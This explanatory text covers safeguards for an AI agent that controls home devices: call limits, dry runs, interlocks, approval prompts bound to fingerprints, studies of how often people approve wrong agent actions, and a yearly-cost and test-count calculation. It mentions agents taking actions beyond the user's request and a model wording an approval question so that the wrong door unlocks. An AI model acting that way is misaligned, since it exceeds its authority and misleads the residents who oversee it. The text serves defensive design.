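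If each call can raise the temperature by at most two degrees, three calls can still raise it by six, so the total change over time needs a limit too. Limiting the number of calls does little about an occasional wrong choice, but it limits the damage when a program gets stuck repeating a call. In an earlier test, one small model made 274 directory-listing calls in a single run. A limit of five calls a day would keep the same fault from pressing a garage-door button more than five times that day.

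In a dry run, the tool reports what it would do without doing it. This is most useful when one call has several effects. A dry run of the scene "guests arriving" would show that it unlocks the front door as well as turning on the lamps. The result applies only to what the program checked. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ties each successful trial run to a fingerprint of the report it tested and requires a new trial after any change to the report.

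An interlock is a limit built into the device. A lock can relock itself after 30 seconds, a heater can cut out when it overheats, and a garage door can stop when something blocks it. These limits still work if the house computer crashes or the gate has a bug. They also limit the damage from a call that everyone, including the resident, thought was right.

### What the question should contain

If the model writes the question for an escalated call, it may ask "Shall I let Anna in?" while the call unlocks the back door. The resident says yes, and the wrong door opens. Code should instead build the question from the call's arguments:

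> Unlock the BACK DOOR? You said: "let Anna in".

Putting the request next to the action makes a substitution easier to spot. If the model adds an explanation, Joshi recommends putting the program's own reason for asking before it, because a model can describe a dangerous call calmly.

The program then has to connect the answer to the right call:

1. Code puts the tool name and arguments into a standard form, with the arguments always in the same order, and computes a fingerprint of the result.
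2. It creates an identifier for the question and stores it with the fingerprint, the resident, the session and an expiry time.
3. When a resident answers, code checks that the identifier matches an open question.
4. Just before execution, code computes the fingerprint again. If any argument has changed or the approval has expired, it asks again.
5. Code marks the approval as used.

Wu and colleagues use this kind of fingerprint, so changing a date in a database query requires new approval. In ten tests with deliberate faults, including changed arguments and duplicate calls, their system caused no unapproved external side effects. Wang (2026) warns in *Approval Laundering* that such a check can't detect side effects that aren't included in the recorded call.

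If questions had no identifiers, a "yes" to one about a lamp could approve an unlock request that appeared a moment later. Joshi also has the stop command withdraw every open question, so a late "yes" does nothing. The program never answers a question itself, however long the resident takes. For a lock, a button on a resident's phone is better than a spoken "yes", because someone on the porch could say it.

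Many programs also let the user choose "always allow". Joshi recommends showing exactly what such a permission covers before saving it, and storing it where the model can't write. The program shouldn't infer this permission from the user's past behaviour. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure more than growing trust.

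### How often people approve the wrong action

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest test, which used the company's coding assistant. In each of 1,053 sessions with paid testers, researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check by a model, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

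Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better question on the approval screen helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen. Each person judged six legitimate actions and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Wrong actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
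|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log too | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the wrong actions and took 33 seconds to decide, twice as long as with the short description. Few residents would spend that long answering a question about a door when they could open it with a key.

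Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. People who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money, and 81% of their rules were "ask". They were asked about 10.9 actions on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested ones they were asked about. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, asking less often didn't by itself make people more careful.

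People also turn off confirmation prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and prompts that didn't explain a command's effect were a factor in 31. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. Residents who had to confirm all 20 of the house's daily commands would answer 7,300 prompts a year, but they might answer only 500 if just unlocking needed confirmation.

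### The risk that remains

A developer can estimate the yearly cost of wrong calls by multiplying five numbers:

yearly cost = calls per year × wrong-choice rate × share passing the gate × share approved or unasked × cost of each wrong call

This example uses a wrong-choice rate of 4%. Gemma4 12B failed 4.3% of the device-control cases in the home-automation benchmark, although some of those failures were missing calls. Gemma4 E4B failed 18.1%, and using that rate would make every result below about four times as large. The other household figures are invented.

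Suppose the residents make 6,000 lamp requests a year, and the gate allows every lamp call without requiring confirmation. Correcting a wrong call takes a resident ten seconds, which costs 5 cents if the resident's time is worth $18 an hour.

6,000 × 0.04 × 1 × 1 × $0.05 = $12 a year

That is 240 wrong lamp calls and 40 minutes of annoyance. Asking about every call would waste far more time than it saved.

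Suppose the locks receive 500 unlock requests a year, the model makes a wrong call on 4% of them, and 90% of those wrong calls pass the gate. That leaves 500 × 0.04 × 0.9 = 18 wrong calls a year that only a resident could stop. If one wrong unlock in a thousand leads to a $5,000 burglary, each wrong unlock costs $5 on average. The approval rates come from Anthropic and from Hossain and colleagues.

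| Treatment | Share approved or unasked | Wrong unlocks a year | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without asking | 100% | 18 | $90 |
| Ask, with Anthropic's approval rate | 86.4% | 15.6 | $78 |
| Ask, with a short description | 55.0% | 9.9 | $50 |
| Ask, with the consequence | 24.2% | 4.4 | $22 |
| Leave unlocking out of the registry | None | 0 | $0 |

If the door relocks itself after 30 seconds and this makes a burglary ten times less likely, each wrong unlock costs 50 cents. The total without any questions is $9 a year, less than half the cost with the best approval screen and an ordinary lock. Using both the approval screen and the self-relocking door would reduce the total to about $2 a year.

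With the short description, the household's average loss of $50 a year comes from about a 1% chance each year of losing $5,000. A family that couldn't afford to lose $5,000 might leave unlocking out of the registry even though the average loss is small.

The approval rates are the least certain part of the calculation because the studies used office and coding tasks. A resident who has just asked for one door may easily notice a question about the other. The factors can also affect each other. If a better model makes one tenth as many mistakes, residents will see wrong questions less often and may pay less attention to them. The risk would then fall by less than a factor of ten.

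### How many tests the model needs

The wrong-choice rate has to come from tests, and a small test with no errors proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n independent tests right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Tests with no errors | 95% upper bound | Wrong unlock proposals in 500 requests |
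|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | Up to 15 |
| 300 | About 1% | Up to 5 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Up to 0.5 |

A developer therefore needs about 3,000 tests without an error to show that the rate is below one in a thousand. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer then needs about 4,700 tests to support the same claim.

Running 3,000 test requests would take about 12 hours at the 14 seconds per call that Gemma4 12B took in the benchmark. Collecting that many real unlock requests would take six years at the house's rate of 500 a year. Generating paraphrases is faster, but they aren't fully independent, because a model that misinterprets "let Anna in" will probably misinterpret "please let Anna in" too. Hossain and colleagues give a similar warning about the scripted variants in their system tests.

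The test requests must also resemble the ones the bound is for. Thousands of lamp commands handled without error are little evidence that lock commands will be handled correctly. If the developer changes the prompt to fix a failed test, passing that test afterwards is not independent evidence, so the new prompt must be tested on fresh requests.

### Why gate code is easier to test

The second lock adds two possible calls, which raises the number of cases for the gate from 1,760 to 1,776. If the gate gives the right answer in all of them, its error rate over those cases is zero, because every case has been tested. The same number of tests on the model without an error would support only the claim that its error rate is under 0.17%.

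Counters and clock times add more inputs. Code can reduce the time to one true-or-false input, whether it is after midnight, and the developer can test that conversion separately at 23:59, at 00:00 and when the clocks change. When rules have too many input combinations to list, a proof can cover them all, as in Agenra's Lean core.

The expected answers in a test still have to be right. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier passed all 738 of their checks, but they derived the expected classes from the same rules the classifier uses, so the checks show only that the code follows the rules. In the house, somebody has to decide, without relying on the rules, what should happen when a guest asks to unlock the back door at one in the morning.

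### What to retest after a change

Kasnesis and colleagues advise rechecking the choice of model whenever the prompts or models change, and published their tests as a script for this reason. The gate needs to be checked on a different schedule.

| Change | Test the model | Test the gate and devices |
|---|---|---|
| Model file, including its quantisation | All requests | Look for needless refusals |
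| Prompt, chat template or serving software | All requests | Look for needless refusals |
| New tool or device | All requests, plus ones that could confuse it with an old device | Every case, plus the new device's class, limits and undo |
| Gate rule | Requests where the model reacts to a refusal | Every case |
| Device software | Only if the tool's description or behaviour changes | Interlocks, undo and sensor readings |

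A new model file needs the full test because the old error bound applies to a different model. Rerunning a few hundred old requests first is a quick way to find a large loss of accuracy, but that is too few to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand. Until the full test is finished, the developer can leave lamp control enabled and remove the unlocking tool from the registry.

Changes to device software are easy to miss because they may happen automatically. If an update turns off the lock's automatic relocking, each wrong unlock again costs $5 instead of 50 cents, and every test of the model and the gate will still pass.
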